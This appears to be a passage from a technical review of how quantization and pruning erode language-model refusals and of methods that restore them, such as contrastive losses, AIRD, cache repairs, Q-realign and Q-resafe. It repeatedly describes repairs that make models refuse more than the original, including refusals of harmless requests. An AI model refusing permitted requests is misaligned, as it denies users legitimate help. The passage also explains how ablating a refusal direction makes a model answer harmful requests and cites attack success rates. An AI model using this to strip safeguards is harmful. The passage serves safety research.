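| Quantized model | First term | Second term | Loss |
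|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), an exact copy | 0 | 1.76 | −1.76 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.14 | 3.82 | −3.68 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.37 | 5.89 | −5.53 |

Moving beyond the fine-tuned model raises the first term of the loss slightly but lowers the second by much more. As the second token's probability approaches zero, the loss falls without limit.

Because KL divergence is never negative, the loss is at least −KL(p_PT ‖ q), a bound that depends on the quantized model. The proof in the appendix wrongly replaces q with p_FT, which makes the bound fixed.

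Writing the loss for any α as a single sum makes the general behaviour clear:

loss = −Σ [p_FT(y) − α p_PT(y)] log q(y) + constant.

If the bracket is negative for some token, pushing that token's probability towards zero lowers the loss forever. When α = 1, the brackets sum to zero, so at least one must be negative unless the two reference models agree exactly. Differentiating with respect to a token's raw output score gives

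(1 − α) q(y) − [p_FT(y) − α p_PT(y)].

At α = 1 the first part disappears, leaving p_PT(y) − p_FT(y), which does not depend on the quantized model. Training therefore applies the same push at every step, however far the model has already moved. This is a plausible cause of the exploding perplexity, and it applies to likely and unlikely tokens alike.

### Overshooting the fine-tuned model

When α is below 1 and every bracket is positive, the loss does have a minimum:

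q = (p_FT − α p_PT) / (1 − α) = p_FT + [α / (1 − α)] (p_FT − p_PT).

The second form shows that the distribution that minimises the loss overshoots the fine-tuned model's, moving further from the pre-trained model's. At α = 0.75, the overshoot is three times the change that fine-tuning made. For example, if the pre-trained model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the minimum is at 0.96 and 0.04. Fine-tuning raised the first token's probability by 2 percentage points, and minimising the loss would raise it by another 6.

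The overshoot is a ninth of the fine-tuning change at α = 0.10, equal to it at 0.50 and infinite at 1.00. Perplexity with the full-vocabulary loss follows a similar pattern. It rises slowly at first, reaches 10.68 at α = 0.75 and then explodes.

Even at α = 0.75, the minimum exists only if no token has lost more than a quarter of its pre-trained probability, and among 128,000 tokens, at least one almost certainly has. Training can still be stable, probably because the transformations limit how far the outputs can move and because the push on a rare token's score is never larger than α times its pre-trained probability.

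Even with CAQ's token sets, the loss has no minimum. In the earlier example, "Sure" was in the push set but not the pull set. Suppose the quantized model cuts the probability of "Sure" from 5% to 0.5% and keeps the ratio between "I" and "Sorry" the same. The pull term stays at zero, but the loss falls from −0.89 for an exact copy to −2.02. Lowering the probability of "Sure" further would reduce the loss without limit. The same is true of any token that is in the push set but not the pull set, and there will be at least one unless the two sets of 500 are identical.

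The sets remove the push from more than 127,000 tokens. This worked well in the experiments, where CAQ's perplexity rose only from 8.28 to 8.43 across the whole range of α. The formula doesn't explain why choosing the most changed tokens was so much safer than choosing the most likely ones. The two choices should overlap heavily, since a token needs a high probability in at least one model to show a large difference.

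For refusals, overshooting could mean that the compressed model refuses more often than the fine-tuned model. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses a harmless request that sounds dangerous 30% of the time, and the pre-trained model refuses it 26% of the time. If the loss acted directly on the choice to refuse, it would be lowest at a refusal rate of 42% when α = 0.75. The real effect may be far smaller, because the calibration text contains no such requests and the rounding grid restricts what the model can do. But tests of CAQ on refusals should include harmless requests, because a rise in refusals of harmful ones could otherwise look like better preservation.

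A target beyond the fine-tuned model, further from the pre-trained one, might help if rounding tended to pull the outputs back towards the pre-trained model, because the two errors would partly cancel. But the squared rounding error has no such general bias, as the example of the cancelling pre-trained weights showed. Experiments would be needed to find out whether W4A4 rounding has this bias in practice.

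### SafetyBench doesn't measure refusal

*SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) contains questions in seven categories: offensiveness, unfairness and bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics and morality, and privacy and property. One question asks which of several ways to stop food drying out in a microwave are safe. Each question has one correct answer, so scoring takes little work and needs no judge. A model that guesses scores 36.7.

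Choosing the safe option is different from declining a harmful request, so *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats SafetyBench as a test of how well a model understands safety, to be used alongside tests that attack the model.

SafetyBench doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and a model that refuses nearly all of them can still score low. Llama 2 7B Chat refused 99.0% of HarmBench requests in Nguyen and Lin's tests with uncompressed input. On SafetyBench it scored 58.8 in English without worked examples, the second-lowest result among the models that Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested that way. In Wee and colleagues' results, it scored 50.0, lower than the pre-trained version of Mistral 7B, which scored about 56 without any fine-tuning.

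Zhang, Lei and colleagues checked whether the scores predict what models write. They turned 70 difficult questions into ordinary user queries and judged six models' answers by hand. When the queries listed the same options as the questions, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and the share of safe answers was 0.99. For open-ended queries it was 0.91, but safety varied much less than accuracy. The weakest model got 22.9% of the questions right and answered 75.7% of the open-ended queries safely, while the strongest got 78.6% right and answered 91.4% safely.

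That is roughly 0.3 points of safer writing for each point of accuracy. If the ratio held for compressed models, CAQ's 2.1-point accuracy gain over KL divergence would correspond to about 0.6 points of safer writing. The comparison was also between six different models, so it gives little evidence about whether two compressed versions of one model differ in the same way. None of the queries was an attempt to get harmful help, which is when a refusal matters.

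Wee and colleagues also tested harmful requests from AdvBench, which is closer to the behaviour at issue. However, they ran this test only on Qwen2 7B, not on Llama 3.1, the model used for the central result.

### Better reconstruction also raised the safety scores

The largest safety losses that Wee and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that perplexity fails to track safety under quantization. At W4A4, plain rounding and GPTQ without any transformation reduced Llama 3.1 8B's SafetyBench score to 37.5 and 36.6, which is what guessing would produce. Perplexity rose to 118 and 61, and the MMLU scores of 26% and 24% are also about what guessing among four options would give. These models had lost nearly all their capabilities, and any quality check, including perplexity, would have rejected them.

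The older methods that did produce working models show safety improving along with perplexity:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | SafetyBench | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 51.6 | 7.88 | 46.5 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 54.8 | 7.67 | 47.1 |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 54.9 | 7.68 | 48.2 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 57.5 | 7.28 | 48.9 |

The methods rank in the same order on both measures, apart from a 0.01 perplexity difference between QuaRot and SpinQuant on Llama 2. Qwen2 follows the same pattern. All these models use 4 bits, so the trend isn't just an effect of higher precision. On Llama 3.1, switching from DuQuant to OSTQuant raised the SafetyBench score by 5.9 points without any behavioural term in the loss. Adding the push then raised it by less than half as much.

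CAQ is the exception, with a higher safety score than OSTQuant despite slightly worse perplexity. So the results support a modest version of the claim, that better reconstruction preserves most of what SafetyBench measures and a loss that includes the pre-trained model may preserve a little more.

### Is away from the pre-trained model towards safety?

Pushing the compressed model away from its pre-trained version relies on the assumption that the pre-trained model is less safe wherever it differs from the fine-tuned one. This holds in most SafetyBench categories, but not all. On offensiveness, the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B has a listed score of 69.4 and the fine-tuned model 56.8, so the push would move the compressed model away from the better answers.

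However, the offensiveness score of 69.4 may be a misprint. The pre-trained model's seven category scores average 53.4, but its overall score is 50.3. In every other row for Llama 3.1, the two figures agree to within about a point, and an offensiveness score near 49 would make them agree here too. Mistral 7B is a smaller example without this problem. Fine-tuning lowered its mental health score from 60.4 to 57.3.

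The results by category also cast doubt on where CAQ's gains come from. An early version of the paper says they were largest in offensiveness and illegal activities, which safety training targets directly. But on Llama 3.1, CAQ scored 1.2 and 2.8 points higher than OSTQuant in those categories, and 8.4 points higher in the privacy and property category, where the compressed model scored slightly above the uncompressed one.

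In Llama 2 7B, the largest gain was in offensiveness, where the score rose from 51.1 to 58.6. But the uncompressed chat model scored only 48.2 in that category, slightly worse than guessing, and the version badly damaged by GPTQ scored 52.5. CAQ cannot have reached 58.6 by preserving an ability that the chat model didn't have. Over the other six categories, CAQ's average was slightly lower than OSTQuant's.

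## Can an objective protect the internal features or weights that produce refusals?

While the contrastive loss acts on a model's outputs, other methods act on the activations or weights that produce refusals, and they can restore many of the refusals a compressed model has lost. Restoring them may not require a new objective. In the key-value cache, storing the right values at higher precision recovered up to 97% of lost refusals without adding a behavioural term to the objective. Some methods that target refusal directly make the model refuse more often than the original did, and their developers did not test whether it also refuses harmless requests.

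### Finding the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili compute the refusal direction with a recipe from Arditi and colleagues (2024). They run a model on harmful and harmless instructions, record its activations at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

If a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) on harmful instructions and (1, 1) on harmless ones, r would be (2, 0). They used 128 instructions of each kind to compute a candidate for every layer and every position after the instruction. They then used another 32 of each kind to find the candidate that best controls refusal. Removing that direction from every activation x,

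x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x),

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, should make the model answer harmful requests. Adding r to the activations should make it refuse harmless ones.

One direction passed both tests in every compressed model they tried. Pruning often changed where the best direction arose. In Llama 2 7B it came from layer 14 before compression, but from layer 12 and four tokens earlier after magnitude pruning. Quantization with AWQ or LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, left its source unchanged. The table shows the cosine similarity between each compressed model's direction and the original's:

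| Compression | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| LLM.int8() | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Wanda, general text | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Wanda, refusals | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | – |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantization is safer than pruning because it preserves this mechanism. But they did not report attack success rates for their quantized models, so they rely on other researchers' results for the link between preserving the mechanism and safety. They also give a compression rate of 50% for every method. For quantization that would mean 8 bits per weight, which rarely does much harm.

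The low similarities after pruning may also exaggerate the change. When the best direction comes from a different layer or position after pruning, the cosine compares directions from two places in the network, which could differ in the original model too. For Llama 3 pruned with general text, the layer and position stayed the same, and the similarity was 0.902. A smaller shift didn't mean better safety, as the earlier comparison of calibration texts showed.

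### Writing the direction back

Chhabra and Khalili's repair, Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD), changes the matrices that write one layer's output into the model's main stream of activations:

W_new = W + α r rᵀ W.

Here W is a matrix in the pruned model, r is the original model's refusal direction, and α is 0.01 or 0.02. The repair multiplies the component of the layer's output along r by 1 + α‖r‖². With α = 0.01 and an r of length 5, that component would grow by 25%. Because the repair only scales the existing component, it can strengthen one that pruning has weakened but can't restore one that pruning has removed.

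Attack success fell in 16 of 20 comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose in one. In Llama 2 pruned with general text, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell by 41%, from 24 in 100 to about 14. Changes in accuracy on the five general tasks ranged from −2.0 to +1.5 points. The Llama 3 results are less reliable, because one of them is an impossible 18.4% fall from a single success in 100 prompts.

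After the repair, Llama 2 pruned with refusals complied with about 10% of plain harmful requests, compared with 16% for the unpruned model. AIRD therefore made the model refuse more than the original, much as the contrastive loss favours overshooting the fine-tuned model. The added term also fills in weights that pruning had set to zero, so that layer loses some of its compression.

### How refusals can fall while the direction survives

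In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal direction barely turned even in quantized models whose refusals had collapsed. This may be partly because the direction is a difference between average activations. If rounding pushes some prompts' activations up along the direction and others down, averaging over 128 prompts reduces the effect about elevenfold. The cosine used to measure the turn also ignores length, so a uniform weakening of the signal would not change it.

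Xu and colleagues offer a simple model of what happens to a single prompt. The model refuses if the prompt's activation exceeds a threshold along some direction. If m is the margin above the threshold and σ is the standard deviation of the rounding noise along that direction, then

probability of losing the refusal = Φ(−m / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of three standard deviations, the model loses 0.1% of such refusals. If the noise triples, it loses 16%. When many prompts have similar margins, they fail at about the same noise level, which could explain Gemma 2 9B's sudden collapse between 3 and 2 bits.

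Preserving only the refusal direction would therefore not be enough to protect refusals. The objective would also have to preserve how far each harmful prompt's activation extends along that direction and how later layers respond.

### Refusal features next to outliers

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou), the 2026 conference version of the cache study, traces lost refusals to the scales used for rounding. A channel is one coordinate of the key or value vectors in the cache. Per-tensor rounding uses one scale for all the channels in a layer, so the channel with the widest range sets the step size for the others. Per-channel rounding gives each channel its own scale.

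With b bits and a range R, the step is R / (2ᵇ − 1), and the mean squared error is about a twelfth of the step squared. If the refusal channels have ranges R_c and the widest channel in the layer has range R, per-channel rounding removes this share of their error:

1 − (average of R_c²) / R².

Suppose the widest channel has a range of 20 and the refusal channels have a range of 2. The formula gives 1 − 4/400 = 0.99, so separate scales would remove 99% of the error. At 3 bits, the shared step is 20/7, or about 2.9, so all the values in a refusal channel that runs from −1 to 1 would round to zero. If the refusal channels had ranges of 18 and 20 instead, separate scales would remove only about 10% of the error.

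Nobody knows in advance which channels matter for refusal, so Xu and colleagues measure the benefit through behaviour. They round one layer's cache at a time and find the layer where this costs the most refusals. They then compare the two kinds of rounding at that layer:

Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) = 1 − (share of refusals lost, per-channel) / (share lost, per-tensor).

Quantization can weaken refusal in three ways. In the first, outlier channels with wide ranges make the rounding too coarse for the quieter channels that carry refusal, so finer scales should help. In the second, the refusal channels are themselves outliers, so finer scales do little and the layer needs more bits. In the third, many layers each lose some of the signal, so repairing one is not enough. Rounding only the first layer of Qwen 2.5 7B to 3 bits removed 68.8% of its refusals, whereas Yi 1.5 9B had 33 layers that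 each removed more than 10% when rounded alone.

The second mode has the least support. Every model tested had a PCR of at least 50%, so none was a clear example. The theory also predicts that refusal channels with wide ranges should survive shared scales fairly well. Yet Qwen 2.5 7B, which Xu and colleagues place in this group, lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits. The formula can explain why finer scales didn't help Qwen, but not why it lost so many refusals in the first place. The claim that refusal features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the representation as a whole also rests on an assumption that they carry very little of its energy, not on a measurement.

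### More precision in the right place

Each repair uses either one scale for every 64 channels or 16-bit storage for selected layers. These are the results on AdvBench for the eight models with substantial losses:

| Model | Cache bits | Repair | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | first 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | finer scales | 91.8% | 2.7% |
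| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | finer scales | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | finer scales | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 3 | first 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 3 | finer scales | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4 | finer scales | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | finer scales | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The most effective repair differed between models. In Qwen, finer scales throughout the cache reduced the loss of refusals only to 88.2%, while protecting two of its 28 layers nearly eliminated it. In Mistral 7B, finer scales worked better than any choice of 16-bit layers that Xu and colleagues tried. OLMo 2 7B, which they had set aside to check the method, lost 64.3% of its refusals on their own prompts before the repair and 1.8% after.

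The repairs use more memory than the reported overheads suggest. Xu and colleagues give 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi, but these figures equal the share of layers protected. Storing two of Qwen's 28 layers at 16 bits instead of 4 makes its cache 21% larger, and storing 15 of Phi's 32 layers at 16 bits instead of 3 triples the size of its cache. Finer scales add much less, perhaps a quarter to half a bit per value. Gemma lost fewer refusals with a plain 3-bit cache than with a repaired 2-bit one.

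The evidence that PCR picks the right repair is also weaker than the evidence that the repairs work. Xu and colleagues report that PCR correctly predicted the direction of the effect of switching to KIVI, a cache quantizer with finer scales, for all eight models. But KIVI never increased the losses, so predicting an improvement every time would have done just as well. DeepSeek had a PCR of 87.5%, yet at 2 bits KIVI recovered only 22% of its lost refusals.

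A test with rotations is more convincing, because a rotation could help or harm. At 2 bits, a rotation before rounding eliminated Gemma's loss, reduced Mistral's by 33 points and Llama 3.1's by 16, and increased Qwen's by 12. The models' PCR values follow the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

These results favour improving fidelity over adding a behavioural term to the objective, at least for the cache. The repairs restore refusals by reducing rounding error, which brings the compressed cache closer to the original, and none of them rewards refusing. Adding a safety instruction before the user's message was less dependable. At 2 bits, it reduced Mistral 7B's refusal losses by 35 points but increased Llama 3.1's by 16, perhaps because the instruction is also stored in the damaged cache.

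The method still relies on measuring behaviour, because it finds the vulnerable layer by counting lost refusals on harmful prompts. The basic cache quantizer has no calibration objective, so these experiments cannot show whether a reconstruction loss alone would put the precision in the right place. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) take the other approach and add a soft penalty to cache compression, based on a refusal anchor.

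### Moving harmful prompts across a boundary

Q-realign, which Tan and colleagues introduced in January 2026, adds a behavioural term to weight quantization. It addresses a different problem from the one considered so far: a developer has fine-tuned a safe chat model on partly harmful data, and the model has stopped refusing. Faithful compression would preserve this damage, so Q-realign tries to repair it while quantizing.

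For each layer, Tan and colleagues first train a linear probe on the safe model's activations, using 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. The probe gives each activation h a score w · h + b, which is positive on the harmful side of a boundary. They then quantize the fine-tuned model with a loss that depends on the prompt:

- on a benign prompt, ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖², the ordinary layer-output error
- on a harmful prompt, λ log(1 + exp(−(w · ĥ + b)))

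The hats mark quantized values, and λ sets the strength of the second term. Before multiplying by λ, a harmful prompt with a score of −2 adds 2.13 to the loss, and one with a score of 2 adds 0.13. This contribution approaches zero as the score rises, so the loss, unlike the contrastive one, cannot fall without limit. The method learns scaling factors and clipping thresholds but does not change the underlying weights. Calibration uses 150 harmful and 50 benign prompts and no example refusals.

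Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on everyday instructions, with 10% harmful examples mixed in, and applied Q-realign at 8 bits for weights and activations:

| Model | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, Q-realign | MMLU, fine-tuned | MMLU, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3 | 72.8 |

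The best competing defence left Llama 2 at 15.0%. The harmful calibration prompts came from BeaverTails and the test prompts from AdvBench, so the improvement carried over to another dataset. Repairing a 7-billion-weight model took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The experiment shows that the choice of scales and thresholds can greatly change refusals, even at 8 bits, but it doesn't show that the same loss would recover refusals lost to 4-bit rounding. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 13.6% of the time and its MMLU score fell to 45.4. With 4-bit weights and activations, the harmful rate was only 2.9%, but the MMLU score was 28.4, close to guessing, and the answers became less coherent. Calibrating on harmful prompts alone also produced incoherent text, which the safety test counted as harmless.

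### Preferring the original model's answers

Chen and colleagues' Q-resafe, from June 2025, repairs a model after quantization. For each prompt, the original model writes one answer and the quantized model writes another. Training then treats the original's answer, y₊, as preferred and the quantized model's, y₋, as rejected, using direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] ).

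π is the model in training, π₀ is the quantized model before the repair, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the loss responds. At the start π equals π₀, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket equals log 4. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

The loss contains no measure of harm, although Chen and colleagues present this as a safety method. It rewards answering like the original model, much as an output-matching objective does, and also penalises answering like the quantized model. It needs no human labels, but it treats the original model's answer as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected even when both are good answers to a harmless question.

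To limit side effects, Q-resafe trains only the weights with the highest scores |W · ∇L|, where W is the weight and ∇L is the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to it. The next table shows results for a 4-bit Llama 2 7B Chat model after training on pairs built from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. MT-Bench rates answer quality from 1 to 10. The uncompressed model had an attack success rate of 0.3% and an MT-Bench score of 6.65.

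| Share of weights trained | Attack success rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.2% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 |

Restoring nearly all the refusals required training 60% of the weights, so the weights important for refusal were not a small, separate group. The MT-Bench score also rose above the original model's, so training did more than undo the effects of compression.

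The table provides the best evidence so far that imitating the original on ordinary conversations can restore refusals. However, rounding probably caused little of the initial damage, because the starting model's attack success rate matches that of QLoRA, which also trains the model on data. In a fairer test of damage from rounding, which used three formats that don't train the model, Q-resafe lowered attack success from 19.2% to 5.2% with LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% with NF4 and from 35.2% to 6.0% with FP4. The 19.2% rate is surprisingly high for 8 bits, but the test instructed the model to "always execute users' instructions", which may have made its refusals unusually fragile.

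Chen and colleagues also compared DPO with ordinary fine-tuning. Starting from a QLoRA model, ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 26.9%, while DPO and Q-resafe both reached 2.4%. With another quantization method, attack success was 12.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.5% after DPO and 1.6% after Q-resafe. This suggests that training the model away from its damaged answers helps, in addition to training it towards good ones. But ordinary fine-tuning uses a single written answer, so the result doesn't show that training away from damaged answers would work better than matching the original model's full output probabilities.

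### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

A third approach is to find the weights that matter for a behaviour and leave them unrounded. Critical Weight Protection, which Al Hakim and colleagues proposed in January 2026, scores each weight as

score = I(behaviour) − β · I(general).

A weight's sensitivity, I, is the average squared gradient of a loss with respect to that weight, which estimates its diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix. The safety score uses AdvBench to measure sensitivity for the behaviour and everyday instructions to measure it for the general term. The method adds this score to a fairness score, which compares the model's losses on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. With β = 1, a weight with sensitivities of 5 for safety and 4 for general text gets a safety score of 5 − 4 = 1. A weight with sensitivities of 3 and 0.5 gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and has priority,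 because it matters more specifically for safety.

Al Hakim and colleagues kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first two columns show the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and the last three show the share of safe answers on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests:

| Version | Do-Not-Answer | HEx-PHI | English, safe | Korean, safe | Arabic, safe |
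|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1% | 9.7% | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| AWQ | 6.0% | 9.0% | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| AWQ, protected weights | 4.3% | 7.3% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |

AWQ had done no harm on the first two tests, so there was nothing to restore. In Korean and Arabic, protecting weights raised the share of safe answers to 51 and 57 points above the original model's. Leaving some weights unchanged cannot by itself make a model safer than the original, so either rounding the other weights changed the model's behaviour or the rise comes from how the judge classified the answers. A rise this large could include many refusals of harmless requests.

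Memory is also a problem. With 60% of weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the record of which weights use which precision. An 8-bit floating-point version of the whole model takes less space and stayed within 1.5 points of the original on all five measures in the table. Protecting only 20% of the weights reduces the average to 6.4 bits. Do-Not-Answer attacks then succeeded 4.8% of the time, but accuracy on SafetyBench fell to 73.8%, below plain AWQ's 75.9%.

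The choice of score seems to matter less than Al Hakim and colleagues suggest. They report that their score outperforms Q-resafe's, and it did on HEx-PHI and, in most cases, on stereotypes. But on Do-Not-Answer, protecting the weights selected by Q-resafe's score gave lower attack success at all three levels of protection.

### Costs and side effects

The methods differ considerably in what they require:

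| Method | Prompts | Reference model | Training | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRD | harmful and harmless | the original | none | some pruned weights in one layer |
| Cache repairs | harmful | the original | none | finer scales or 16-bit layers |
| Q-realign | harmful and benign | the safe model before fine-tuning | scales and thresholds | little or none |
| Q-resafe | any, without labels | the original or another safe model | weight updates, 1.2 GPU-hours | 3.5 GB instead of 2.8 GB for Llama 2 7B |
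| Critical Weight Protection | harmful, stereotyped and general | none besides the model itself | none, only gradients | up to 60% of weights at 16 bits |

Q-realign most clearly risks over-refusal, because its loss rewards moving everything labelled harmful further across the boundary. A question about killing a computer process may lie close to that boundary, and 50 ordinary prompts may not be enough to keep it on the harmless side. Q-resafe guards against this only if its training prompts include such questions, because the original model would normally answer them and its answers would become the preferred ones. None of the three objectives was tested on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

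Reusing the same prompts to develop and test a method can also make it look more effective than it is. Chhabra and Khalili used AdvBench both to find the refusal direction and to test the repair. Critical Weight Protection avoids this for safety by testing on other datasets, but for fairness it selects weights and tests on different parts of StereoSet.

It is the only one of the three objectives tested on another trained behaviour, and the results are mixed. Protection raised Qwen 2.5 7B's combined StereoSet score from 64.9 with AWQ to 66.7, above the original model's 64.2. On Jigsaw, a test of bias in recognising toxic comments, it raised Gemma 7B's score from 0.41 to 0.48. But the original scored only 0.49, and guessing would give 0.50, so the model had no real ability to recover. Chen and colleagues measured general answer quality, and Tan and colleagues measured task accuracy. Neither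 measure would necessarily show whether protecting refusals had made the model less honest, worse at handling private information or less willing to express uncertainty.
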